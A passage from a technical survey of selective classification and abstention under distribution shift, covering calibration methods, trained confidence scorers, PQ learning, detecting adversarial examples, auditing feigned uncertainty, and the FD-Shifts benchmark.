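Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortions got stronger. Its ECE was still lower than the uncorrected network's throughout the table. The ensembles' calibration worsened least, and they were also the most accurate on distorted images. Their advantage doesn't come simply from having more weights, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

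Applying dropout only in the last layer hardly helped on CIFAR-10, probably because all the runs share the same features. If blurring makes a bear's features resemble an ape's, every run starts from those misleading features.

### Inputs from none of the known classes

Ovadia and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers. Temperature scaling looked best on these images because its predictions had the highest entropy of any method.

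A cautious classifier should have high entropy on unfamiliar images, but a temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar ones. Rejection depends on how much the two groups' entropies overlap, which the average for one group doesn't determine. In a test on newsgroup posts, the researchers plotted entropy for posts from both familiar and unfamiliar newsgroups. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise entropy on the unfamiliar posts, and only the ensembles consistently had higher entropy on those than on the familiar ones. When the test data mixed familiar and unfamiliar text, the ensembles' confident answers were also the most accurate.

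Even the best method could be far from adequate. The researchers trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, every method, including ensembles, was right less than 65% of the time.

### When correcting the confidence makes it worse

The study's largest dataset contained 37 million records of online advertisements, and the task was to predict whether a user would click. The researchers simulated shift by replacing some of the categories in each record with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles also raised it, to 10.0%, while dropout reduced it to 8.5%.

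A fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, would explain the first result. Shift tends to lower accuracy faster than confidence, so the correction then raises confidence when it should lower it. Hekler and colleagues found this with EVA, one of the newer, underconfident networks they tested. At the two strongest distortion levels, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points compared with no correction.

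The newer networks were underconfident without correction, so when their accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs of the same classes, it moved closer to their confidence. Their ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ImageNet, while that of the older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. The newer networks' confidence scores had not become better at distinguishing correct predictions from mistakes.

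Ensembles kept their advantage in a later study. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction they combined it with. Starting from a large pretrained network also helped.

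For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the held-out data used for the correction, but this often made calibration worse on familiar data. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), the mainstream approach is instead to weight the held-out examples, as in conformal risk control under covariate shift.

### Plain confidence against a trained scorer

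Most of these results concern calibration, but *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested abstention directly. It used a version of the language model BERT trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers each question by picking a stretch of words from the passage, so its "classes" are all the stretches it could pick.

Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which included news articles, trivia and questions that require combining several facts. Every question had an answer in its passage, so this is also covariate shift. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of those from four of the other datasets, and 18% of those from the fifth.

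The correctness scorer was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It predicted whether BERT's answer was right from seven numbers: the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities. The researchers trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that were not used to train BERT and 1,600 questions from a foreign dataset, and used another 400 of each to choose its settings. The foreign questions in the test always came from a different dataset, so the scorer's training data included none of that kind. Five foreign datasets give 20 such pairs of training and test datasets, and the results are averages over all of them.

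The table shows how many test questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right. The last two columns use probabilities averaged over 30 runs with dropout.

| Confidence score | 80% right | 90% right | 80% right, with dropout | 90% right, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Maximum probability, foreign data added to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% | 59.6% | 30.4% |
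| Scorer trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Scorer trained on SQuAD and foreign data | 56.1% | 29.4% | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT got about 60% of the mixed questions right. Even with every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, a system that must be 80% accurate on the questions it answers could therefore answer at most 0.6/0.8, or about 75%, of the full set. Without dropout, the scorer closed 29% of the gap between plain confidence and that limit, answering about 630 more of the 8,000 test questions at the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from training a scorer at all, and the foreign data added 2.4 percentage points.

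Dropout alone did slightly better than the scorer without it. Adding the scorer to dropout still helped, by 2.5 points at 80% accuracy and 5.4 points at 90%, but the foreign data then contributed less than two points. The choice depends partly on computation, since dropout requires 30 runs of BERT and access to its internal workings, while the scorer requires one run and a small forest.

Dropout worked well only when the runs were averaged. Using the variance between runs as the score reduced coverage at 80% accuracy to 24.5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet experiment also measured how much the output varied, which may be why dropout did so much worse than the softmax score there.

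### What the scorer learned

Plain confidence failed because BERT's accuracy at the same confidence differed between the two halves of the test. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on foreign ones. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind at that confidence. A threshold can only accept all 200, with 125 (62.5%) answered correctly, or reject them all. A scorer that can tell the two kinds apart can accept only the SQuAD questions and reach 80%.

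When Kamath and colleagues removed passage length from the scorer's inputs, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, a loss of more than half of the scorer's advantage over plain confidence. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but passage length also differs greatly between the datasets, so the scorer could use it to predict which dataset a question came from. Removing all the probabilities reduced coverage to 24.6%.

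The scorer also made little difference when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from other datasets. It helped by comparing questions across the two groups.

Predicting a question's source isn't enough by itself to decide when to abstain. The researchers trained a familiarity scorer with the same design, data and seven inputs, but its task was to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. Rejecting questions by its score gave a coverage of only 37.9%, ten points below plain confidence. The scorer rejected questions from outside SQuAD that BERT would have answered correctly, and it did little to identify BERT's mistakes on SQuAD.

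An overall accuracy target can hide a large difference between the groups. With the correctness scorer set to reach 80% accuracy overall, 68% of the answered questions came from SQuAD, and the system got 89% of those right. It got only 60% of the foreign questions it answered right. A user who asks mostly foreign questions would therefore see accuracy much closer to 60% than 80%.

### Which foreign data it needed

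The scorer beat plain confidence for all 20 pairs of foreign training and test datasets, and by more when the two datasets were similar. The gains were largest when it was trained on one of the two datasets whose passages came from web search results and tested on the other. No training dataset helped much on HotpotQA, the one whose questions require combining facts.

If developers can get examples of the questions their users will ask, they should use them to train the main model rather than a scorer. Adding such examples to BERT's training data and using its plain confidence gave a better AURC (0.164) than training a scorer on the same examples (0.179). Training a scorer is the better use of out-of-domain data only when that data differs from the questions users will ask.

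Kamath and colleagues also tested questions from a later version of SQuAD that have no answer in the passage. These are the closest thing in their study to new-class shift, since any answer BERT could pick is wrong. Unlike the foreign questions, they look just like the training data. Treating every rejected question as unanswerable gave the right result 54.0% of the time with the scorer and 53.1% with plain confidence, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response. The probabilities and the passage length give little sign that the answer is missing.

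### Rejecting inputs whose confidence is unreliable

A doctor may need a reliable probability more than a confident answer. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably right, but the 30% is what should guide treatment. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, therefore train a selector g that rejects inputs for which the model's probability f is likely to be off. The aim is calibration among the accepted inputs:

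$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha,\; g(X) = 1\bigr) = \alpha$$

To put their simplest example in hospital terms, suppose half the scans come from an old machine and half from a new one. The model's predicted risks are correct for the old machine and 20 points too low for the new one. Among all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 40% develop cancer. Rejecting every scan from the new machine leaves the remaining predictions perfectly calibrated. A confidence threshold can't do this, because both machines produce the same range of predicted risks.

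The selector is a small network. Its inputs include the model's confidence and several measures of how far the scan's features lie from the training data, so it combines the two kinds of scorer. With $r_i$ as the confidence on example i and $y_i$ as 1 or 0 for the outcome, the main part of its training loss is based on

$$\sum_{i,j} (y_i - r_i)^2\,(y_j - r_j)^2\; g(x_i)\, g(x_j)\, k(r_i, r_j)$$

where k is larger the closer the two confidences are. Accepting two examples is costly when their confidences are similar and both are far from the outcomes. A second term stops the selector from rejecting everything.

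This loss is an upper bound on the calibration error, but it also penalises uncertain predictions that are well calibrated. A calibrated 50% prediction always has a squared error of 0.25, while a calibrated 95% prediction averages about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the selector somewhat towards rejecting well-calibrated predictions near 50%.

Fisch and colleagues prepared the selector for shift by training it on altered copies of the training data, concentrating on the alterations that harmed calibration most. For images, they applied random chains of operations such as rotation and contrast changes. The tests used 15 other kinds of distortion on CIFAR-10 and similar ones on ImageNet. Averaged over levels of coverage, the selector's calibration error was 18% to 25% lower than that of standard methods such as rejecting by confidence. Two common outlier detectors sometimes left the accepted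 predictions worse calibrated than rejecting nothing would have.

For lung cancer, the researchers tested a model trained on scans from a national screening trial on 1,337 scans from a Boston hospital with a different mix of patients. Rejecting by confidence kept mostly patients with a predicted risk near zero and turned away a disproportionate share of those who later developed cancer, a problem that error rates can hide. The trained selector's rejections were less lopsided. The researchers could simulate shift only by changing how often each of the trial's 33 hospitals appeared in training, which they describe as relatively weak preparation.

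### Satellite images in 2026

Large pretrained networks have not removed the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a single layer on top to classify land use and similar categories. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

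The table gives results for clouds. Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ordering. The last column rescales it so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. These rescaled values are approximate because they are calculated from averages over all encoders and datasets.

| Clouds | Accuracy | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders | Excess AURC | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
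| None | 84% | 3% | 4% | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Strength 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Strength 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident 10% of images fell to about zero as the distortion grew, and became slightly negative for a few encoders. Part of that fall would occur even with a perfect ranking, because rejecting only mistakes would raise accuracy by 9 points when it starts at 84%, but by less than 2 when it starts at 15%. The rescaled values show that the ranking also got much worse, though it did not become random. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports the same trend, with selective accuracy falling further below its ceiling as shift increases.

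Under the heaviest clouds, no ranking of the images by confidence would have been enough. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes shifts that leave the answer recoverable from shifts that remove the evidence for it, and full cloud cover removes the evidence. The system should then reject nearly every image, which requires confidence to fall for all of them together, but average confidence was still about 65% when accuracy was 15%. A threshold chosen on clear images would keep accepting cloudy ones, so abstention here depends on the confidence values as well as their order.

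The usual corrections did not lower confidence enough. At cloud strength 3, temperature scaling barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE, which was 40.0% without it and 40.3% with it. Ensembles helped some encoders considerably and made others worse. These ensembles were weaker than those of 2019 because their five members shared one encoder and differed only in the final layer, which made them similar to the last-layer methods that had done poorly in the earlier study. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which represents a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

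Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders stay confident on distorted images because their features change too little to move the logits much. On a scale where 1 means that the arrangement of features is unchanged, distorted images scored 0.82 with the satellite encoders and 0.61 with the others. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest confident mistakes. The researchers recommend looking for signs of shift in the features instead of the softmax. But if their explanation is right, a score based on feature distance would have the least change to detect in the encoders that most need it.

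## 2020–2025: Abstention when someone is trying to defeat it

A spammer or fraudster can search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong and submit them on purpose, whereas clouds and sensor noise are no more likely to affect those inputs than any others.

A low AURC does not limit the harm when an attacker chooses the inputs, because measures like AURC weight each mistake by how often it occurs in the test data. In the table of ten example predictions, a threshold of 0.90 accepts five answers, one of them wrong. If someone submits that misclassified input another 95 times, 96 of the system's 100 answers are wrong, even though the classifier and its measured AURC have not changed. Guaranteed thresholds also lose their guarantee, because the attacker's inputs are not exchangeable with the held-out examples.

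In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues showed that an attacker could defeat SelectiveNet, which they trained on eight lowercase handwritten letters. Its error rate on ordinary letters was 0.02%. They then took one misclassified image of each letter and added thousands of copies to the test data, each with one pixel slightly changed. The error rate rose to 77%.

An attacker can also target the scorer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier err. If the system can abstain, the attacker must find an alteration that both fools the classifier and gives the input a score above the threshold. Researchers often tested detectors only against alterations designed to fool the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that examined ten such detectors and bypassed them all.

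### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Despite this, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a learner can limit its errors on test inputs of any kind. In their model, called PQ learning, training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from any distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. With f as the true labelling, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

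$$P_{x\sim Q}\bigl[h(x)\neq f(x),\; x\in S\bigr] + P_{x\sim P}\bigl[x\notin S\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is the share of test inputs that the system answers wrongly, and the second is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. In general, there is no useful limit on the rejection rate under Q, because a system should reject nearly everything if Q is completely unlike P. But the rejection rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If an attacker replaces 10% of the ordinary inputs, the system rejects at most 10% plus ε of its inputs.

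The model assumes that f belongs to a known family of classifiers C and is the same for both distributions. It therefore covers covariate shift, but not a house number given to the ape-and-bear classifier, since neither label is correct.

The learner needs to see the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose the true class is "positive" inside some interval on a line and "negative" outside it, and all the training examples are negative. The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training inputs, but it could be any of the gaps. Rejecting every input that falls in a gap would mean rejecting almost everything. A learner that sees the test inputs can reject only those in gaps that contain more than, say, five of them, and answer "negative" everywhere else. It then makes at most five mistakes, wherever the interval is.

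The algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to other families of classifiers:

1. Train h on the labelled data.
2. Look for another classifier in C that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when no such classifier exists.

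The true labelling f is a candidate in step 2 because it also fits the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the search could find f and continue. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so with enough training data it rejects few new inputs from P.

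Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a version of the guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm and chooses the test inputs one by one. The learner can withstand this attack because it decides what to reject after seeing those inputs.

### What the guarantee costs

Let v be the VC dimension of C, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Rejectron's error rate under Q is at most 2ε* and its rejection rate under P at most ε*, where

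$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8v\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

A linear boundary on nine measurements has v = 10. With 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled inputs and δ = 5%, the classifier is guaranteed to err on at most 20% of test inputs and reject at most 10% of ordinary ones. With ten million of each, these limits fall to about 2.3% and 1.2%. The number of examples needed grows as v/ε², compared with about v/ε for ordinary learning without noise. The researchers proved that some families of classifiers require the v/ε² rate. Deep networks have a far larger v, so the bound is useless for them at realistic sample sizes.

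Noise weakens the possible guarantees. If the best classifier in C is wrong on 2% of both kinds of input, no learner can guarantee an error rate under Q and a rejection rate under P that are both below 5%.

Step 2 also requires a routine that takes any labelled dataset and finds the classifier in C that makes the fewest mistakes on it. As Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, this is NP-hard even for very simple families, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

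A simplified version may still be practical. Goldwasser and colleagues trained one model to distinguish training letters from unlabelled test letters, then rejected the letters that looked most like test data. With a suitable threshold, both error and rejection rates were low, whether the added test letters were repeated copies of misclassified letters or capitals. This familiarity scorer learns from the inputs the system receives, while outlier exposure relies on a collection chosen in advance. The operator must therefore collect a batch of inputs before deciding which to reject, and repeat the process when the attacker changes tactics.

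### Faster algorithms

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced the routine in step 2 with an easier one. Their algorithm separates the inputs by the class h predicts. Within each group, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs but hardly any training inputs, and rejects the inputs they flag. This needs only "reliable" learning, which almost completely avoids one kind of mistake, such as false positives. They proved that PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard. Even so, PQ learning for rules as simple as "has fur and no tail" would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

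Assuming a particular distribution for the training inputs makes the task easier. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of measurements for a fixed ε. The algorithms look for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, and reject the inputs where it is largest. Suppose a single measurement x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, so that x² averages 1. If a tenth of the test inputs are at x = 10, x² averages about 11 on the test data. Rejecting inputs with x² above 25 removes all of them, along with fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs. This resembles the distance rejection of the 1990s, except that the algorithms use the test data to choose the polynomial.

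*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chrandasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also uses the classifier's predictions when comparing the averages, which extends fast algorithms to more complicated rules. Klivans and colleagues proved that rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs unless the learner can assume something about the training distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies PQ learning to sequences of actions such as driving. The system stops when another policy that also fits the training data would act differently.

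The fast algorithms assume training distributions such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, which photographs do not follow.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

In PQ learning, the system receives a batch of test inputs before it rejects any. Most detectors of adversarial examples must instead accept or reject each input on its own, using a rule fixed in advance. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that abstention helps such detectors much less than researchers had assumed.

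A classifier is robust at distance r on an input x if it gives the right class for every input within r of x. A detector is robust at distance r if it classifies x itself correctly and, for every other input within r, either gives the right class or rejects. The second requirement looks much easier, but a detector that is robust at distance r can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance r/2. The new classifier handles an input z as follows:

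1. Run the detector on z. If it names a class, give that class.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within r/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and give the class it names there.

Suppose z is an altered version of x, at most r/2 away. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Anything the search finds is at most r/2 from z, and therefore at most r from x. The detector never assigns a wrong class within r of x, so the answer is right.

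Conversely, a classifier that is robust at r/2 becomes a detector that is robust at r if it rejects every input within r/2 of an input it classifies differently. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is far too slow for a deep network, so the construction is not a practical defence. But it needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. A detector is therefore suspect if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, and Tramèr found that 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked did so.

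One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 amounted to at least 81% robust accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 20 of its 255 levels. By the reduction, a classifier should reach 81% when the attacker is limited to 10 levels, but the best known classifier reached only 59% at that limit. Such results occurred most often because researchers had tested detectors against fixed attacks that did not target the detector.

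Methods with mathematically certified robustness show the pattern the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4 levels, and a certified detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8 levels.

The reduction concerns small alterations of familiar inputs, so it doesn't rule out detecting unfamiliar inputs in general. An image of a house number, for example, differs from any photograph of an ape by more than a small alteration. The reduction also leaves open whether unlimited computation could make classifiers more robust.

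### Training confidence to fall away from the data

The usual defence, adversarial training, trains a network to classify altered images correctly with high confidence. The network can then still be confidently wrong just beyond the size of alteration it was trained on. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead trained confidence to fall as the alteration grows, so that a threshold can reject what lies beyond. For an alteration of size s, with r as the largest size used in training, the target probabilities are

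$$\lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl\{1, \tfrac{s}{r}\bigr\}\Bigr)^{10}$$

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This is the down-weighting formula with λ in place of p(in|x). With ten classes, the target for the true class is 100% for an unaltered image, 41% at a tenth of the maximum size and 10% at half of it. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images. The other half consists of images altered to give a wrong class as much confidence as possible.

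The researchers set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified ordinary images. For altered images, the table shows the error rate among those an attacker could get past the threshold, taking the worst result from several attacks. Training used only changes of up to 3% per pixel.

| Images | Method | Unaltered | Each pixel by up to 3% | Each pixel by up to 6% | Limited total change | A few pixels |
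|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Ordinary training | 2.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 83.7% |
| | Adversarial training | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 73.6% |
| | Mahalanobis detector | 2.2% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 78.1% | 41.5% |
| | Confidence-calibrated | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| | Adversarial training | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
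| | Mahalanobis detector | 4.9% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 49.8% |
| | Confidence-calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector's 94.1% error rate supports Tramèr's suspicion, since a 3% change is only about 8 levels. The comparison is approximate because the two evaluations set the threshold differently.

Confidence-calibrated training generalised well to kinds of alteration it had not been trained on, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, however, it did slightly worse than adversarial training on the alterations used in training, and both failed on larger ones. In another test, the attack started from random noise and altered it to raise the network's confidence. The calibrated network accepted none of the resulting images, while an adversarially trained one accepted 75%. Unlike ProoD's bound, which is proven, these results cover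 only the attacks tested.

The error rates could be higher against a better attack. On house numbers, the most successful single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6%, but all the runs combined produced 39.1%. Tramèr's reduction provides a separate check on the CIFAR-10 result. With the total change limited to a distance of 2, that result implies a classifier with roughly 48% robust accuracy at a distance of 1. This is plausible, because the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% robust accuracy at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

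### When the owner feigns uncertainty

A model's owner can also abuse abstention. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, the lender makes its model report low confidence for them and sends them through a slow manual review that many will abandon.

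The researchers showed that an owner can do this by retraining a network to give the classes nearly equal probabilities on inputs from a chosen group, with the correct class still slightly ahead. In one test, a network sorted images into 20 categories, and the chosen group was willows, which belonged to the tree category. Accuracy stayed at 92% on willows and 84% overall, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

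Measuring calibration reveals the change. The retraining aimed for a confidence of about 19% on willows, though the network was right on 92% of them. A calibrated network would be right on only 19% of predictions made with that confidence. In the affected confidence bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 58 percentage points.

An auditor can't simply ask for the model's confidences, because the owner could invent them, and the owner may not want to reveal the model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The audit has four steps:

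1. The owner commits to one model, in a way that prevents swapping it later.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference examples.
3. The owner proves that each reported confidence comes from running the committed model on an example.
4. The owner proves that the calibration gap in every bin is below a public limit.

Checking every bin matters because overall ECE can miss a small group. Willows were only 1% of the images in the willow test, and changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can move ECE by at most two points. ECE rose from 6.6% to 18.2%, so unless the reference data contained many more willows, most of the rise must have come from changes to the network's confidence on other images. A more careful owner might avoid those changes, which would keep the rise in ECE small.

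The time and communication required depend on the size of the network. A small model for loan decisions takes 0.42 seconds per reference example. A network that estimates age from faces takes about 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per face, so 1,000 faces would take nearly four days.

The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the affected group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, since networks that nobody has manipulated can also be underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found with ConvNeXt. The method also assumes that the system abstains when its maximum softmax probability is low. If abstention depends on a separate scorer instead, an owner could bias the scorer and leave the classifier calibrated, so an auditor would have to check the scorer's rejections as well.

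## 2022–2024: Trained scores compared with plain confidence

By 2019, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's confidence output had each beaten the maximum softmax probability in tests run by their own inventors, but nobody had compared the three. Jaeger and colleagues compared them in 2022 with a benchmark called FD-Shifts and found that none consistently beat the maximum softmax probability.

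### Four fields with the same goal

Jaeger and colleagues blamed the missing comparisons on a split into four research fields. Researchers in all four wanted to catch a classifier's mistakes in use, but each field had its own test:

- Misclassification detection measured how well a score separated right from wrong predictions, usually by AUROC and on familiar data.
- Out-of-distribution detection measured how well a score separated familiar inputs from new classes, whether or not the classifier was right.
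- Selective classification measured the error rate at chosen levels of coverage, again mostly on familiar data.
- Research on predictive uncertainty used measures that mix ranking with calibration. These require probabilities, which excludes scores such as distances.

The ranking of methods could depend on the metric. Corbière and colleagues had reported a higher AUROC for ConfidNet than for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it did better on both datasets when measured by AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence scores separate correct from incorrect predictions.

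### What FD-Shifts tested

The benchmark's six sets of images are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house numbers, iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (tissue samples that may contain tumours).

The researchers tested each classifier on ordinary images, on covariate shifts such as distortions or tissue samples from another hospital, and on new classes, some similar to the familiar ones and some very different. For the new-class tests, they removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the results would depend mainly on how well a score separated images of new classes from familiar images classified correctly.

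The table gives AURC times 1,000 for convolutional networks. Lower is better. The dropout column uses the maximum softmax probability averaged over 50 runs.

| Images | Shift | Plain softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers' abstention score | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | none | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam | other cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
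| iWildCam | new animals | 217 | 180 | 214 | 246 | 234 |
| BREEDS | none | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | none | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON | another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | distortions | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |

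The trained scores did worst on iWildCam. The network classified about 76% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so a random ordering would score about 240 and a perfect one about 31. Plain softmax scored 62.3 and ConfidNet 143.

All three trained scores were slightly better than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, where their inventors had tested them. ConfidNet also beat softmax on both CAMELYON tests. Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC on ordinary CAMELYON images but did much worse than softmax on images from the other hospital. CAMELYON results varied so much between training runs that the researchers averaged ten runs instead of the usual five. The gains from trained scores were therefore unreliable, and an operator can't easily tell in advance whether a new dataset will behave like CAMELYON or like iWildCam.

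### Familiarity scores and better classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues also tested scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, including the maximum logit, the network's highest raw score before the softmax. For the CIFAR-100 network, this score reduced AURC from 321 to 270 when the unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, but raised it from 70.2 to 87.6 on ordinary test images.

On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance was the best score when the network was trained on some house-number digits and had to reject the others. Its AURC, where lower is better, was 124, compared with 147 for plain softmax. It did worse than softmax on new animals in iWildCam (360 compared with 267) and far worse on known classes that looked different from the training images. On CIFAR-100 images of sub-classes missing from training, its AURC was 158, compared with 70 for softmax.

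Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether dropout scores can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Dropout gives two scores: how uncertain the runs are on average, and how much they disagree. In theory, average uncertainty should reveal ambiguity and disagreement should reveal unfamiliarity. But on new animals in iWildCam, average uncertainty did better, with an AURC of 175 against 218 for disagreement. Average uncertainty was also generally the better score on ordinary test images, as expected, but disagreement did not show the expected advantage under shift. The study therefore concluded that these scores don't clearly distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

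Changing the classifier often helped more than changing the score. With plain softmax, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer reduced AURC from 70.2 to 14.2 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and from 8.19 to 1.89 on BREEDS. The transformer's confidence separated mistakes from correct predictions about as well as the convolutional network's, but the transformer made far fewer mistakes. On iWildCam, the transformer was less accurate, and AURC rose from 62.3 to 86.1.

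### Confidence that rounds to exactly 1

Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence because of rounding error. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, and its logit is Δ below the top class's, softmax gives it a probability of about $e^{-\Delta}$. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once Δ exceeds about 17. Images with gaps of 18 and 30 then have the same confidence, and no threshold can separate them.

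The table shows the effect on plain softmax for the vision transformer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Precision | Predictions affected by rounding | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the softmax, had an AURC of 1.48 on the same images, so it beat softmax computed with 32-bit numbers but lost to softmax computed with 64-bit numbers. The effect of precision was small for most of the convolutional networks, which were less confident. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

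### Keeping the training but discarding the score

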